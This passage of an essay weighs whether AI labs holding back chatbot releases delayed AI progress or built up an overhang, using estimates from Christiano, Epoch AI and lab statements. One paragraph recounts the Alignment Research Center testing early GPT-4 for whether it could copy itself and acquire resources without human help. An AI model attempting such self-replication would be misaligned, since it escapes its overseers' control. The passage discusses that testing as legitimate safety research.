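If progress is 50% faster after the launch, for example, a six-month wait postpones later advances by two months. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would probably have had a similar effect about 15 weeks later. That wait would have postponed later advances by one to four weeks, as Christiano estimated, if the launch made progress about 7% to 36% faster. For an eight-week delay, progress must have more than doubled in speed. A 15-week wait could not cause a 16-week delay, however much the launch sped up progress. The commenter's higher figure makes sense only if GPT-4 might not have set off the same race, or if the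 race had worse effects because of how it began.

Under the same model, if Google's LaMDA could have set off the race 18 months before ChatGPT, Christiano's estimate implies that withholding it out of caution delayed today's models by about one to five months. The lower end of the commenter's range implies a delay of nearly ten months. These rough figures are probably too high, because LaMDA was less finished in 2021 and might have failed with the public, as Meta's BlenderBot did in 2022.

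Dario Amodei's claim that the world "probably gained a few months" from holding back Claude needs the same adjustment. If holding it back delayed the start of the race by three to nine months, Christiano's estimate implies that advanced AI would arrive about one to ten weeks later. That range assumes Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT.

### Did restraint buy time or build up an overhang?

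The case for restraint is that far less money went into language models between 2019 and 2022 than after ChatGPT launched, and relatively few companies were trying to build the largest ones. Researchers therefore had time to work on safety before competition intensified. If Google had launched a popular chatbot in 2021, the rush for chips might have started more than a year earlier. Christiano suggested that how many new people and companies entered the field might matter more than any change in dates. The commenter agreed that this was the greater worry, and thought regulation would be harder to pass once Google and Microsoft were both committed to AI. Once competitors have hired staff and built data centres, no single lab can undo the change by becoming cautious again.

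Opponents answer that restraint only built up an overhang of progress that the public knew little about. The labs kept improving their models, so ChatGPT revealed several years of progress at once, and companies, schools and governments had no chance to adjust in stages. On this view, the early period of low investment gained little time because companies quickly caught up afterwards. OpenAI made a similar case for gradual release in its 2025 statement on safety, arguing that society adapts better to a series of small steps. The argument also suits OpenAI commercially, since it sells the models it releases.

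Epoch AI describes a possible precedent from before these cases, though only as a plausible explanation of how training runs grew. In this account, researchers ran smaller experiments than the available computers allowed until about 2018. When they realised that larger models worked better, the biggest training runs grew quickly until they needed special clusters of chips, and then growth slowed. Chip sales in 2023 followed a similar pattern, jumping and then growing more slowly.

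If such catching up is common, the simple model overstates the effect of restraint, because it leaves out the faster progress that follows a later launch. But companies need about two years to build the largest data centres, and new researchers take time to train, so at least some of the delay in development would probably have lasted even with more spending.

The overhang argument also concerns safety research. Anthropic argued in *Core views* that some dangers and remedies appear only in large models, and Meta complained that researchers could not properly study models available only through an API. Public use of image generators and chatbots, including Bing's, revealed faults that their developers had missed or underestimated.

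Researchers do not always need a public launch to study a model. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The centre found that these versions could not do either effectively, but it was unable to fine-tune the model and never received the final version, which had improved in some relevant ways. Better private access could have solved both problems without letting millions of people use GPT-4. The option of private access weakens the safety argument for early public release, but it also means that labs which shared nothing with outside researchers held back safety work more than they had to.

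The evidence suggests that holding back releases delayed public access by months, or by more than a year in the longest cases, and delayed the development of the most capable models by less. It slowed development mainly by keeping customers and investors from seeing what the models could do. Labs that already had money kept training models, and ChatGPT's popularity later made up for some of the lost investment.

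### What evidence would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the labs' budgets and chip orders from 2021 to 2023. If Google had approved most of the computing for Gemini before ChatGPT came out, ChatGPT's launch had little to do with Gemini. If Google placed the orders in the months after the launch, the commenter's higher estimate becomes more believable. Outsiders may eventually see some of these documents, since Elon Musk's lawsuit has already made many of OpenAI's internal messages public.

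Chip sales from before 2023 would help test the overhang argument. If sales jumped in 2023 and then returned to their earlier trend, companies were probably catching up after unusually low spending. If sales stayed permanently above that trend, the launch added spending that would not have happened otherwise, and delaying it would have slowed development for longer.

One way to test whether early release helped safety research would be to list the field's most important findings of 2023 and check which ones depended on public access to strong models. Findings by people who already had private access would be weak evidence for early release. The case for it would be stronger if many important findings came from people whom no lab would have invited.

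OpenAI could also publish the numbers behind its GPT-4 forecasts. Researchers could then see how much the forecasters expected another six months of delay to slow rivals, and compare the predicted effects of the actual launch with what happened.
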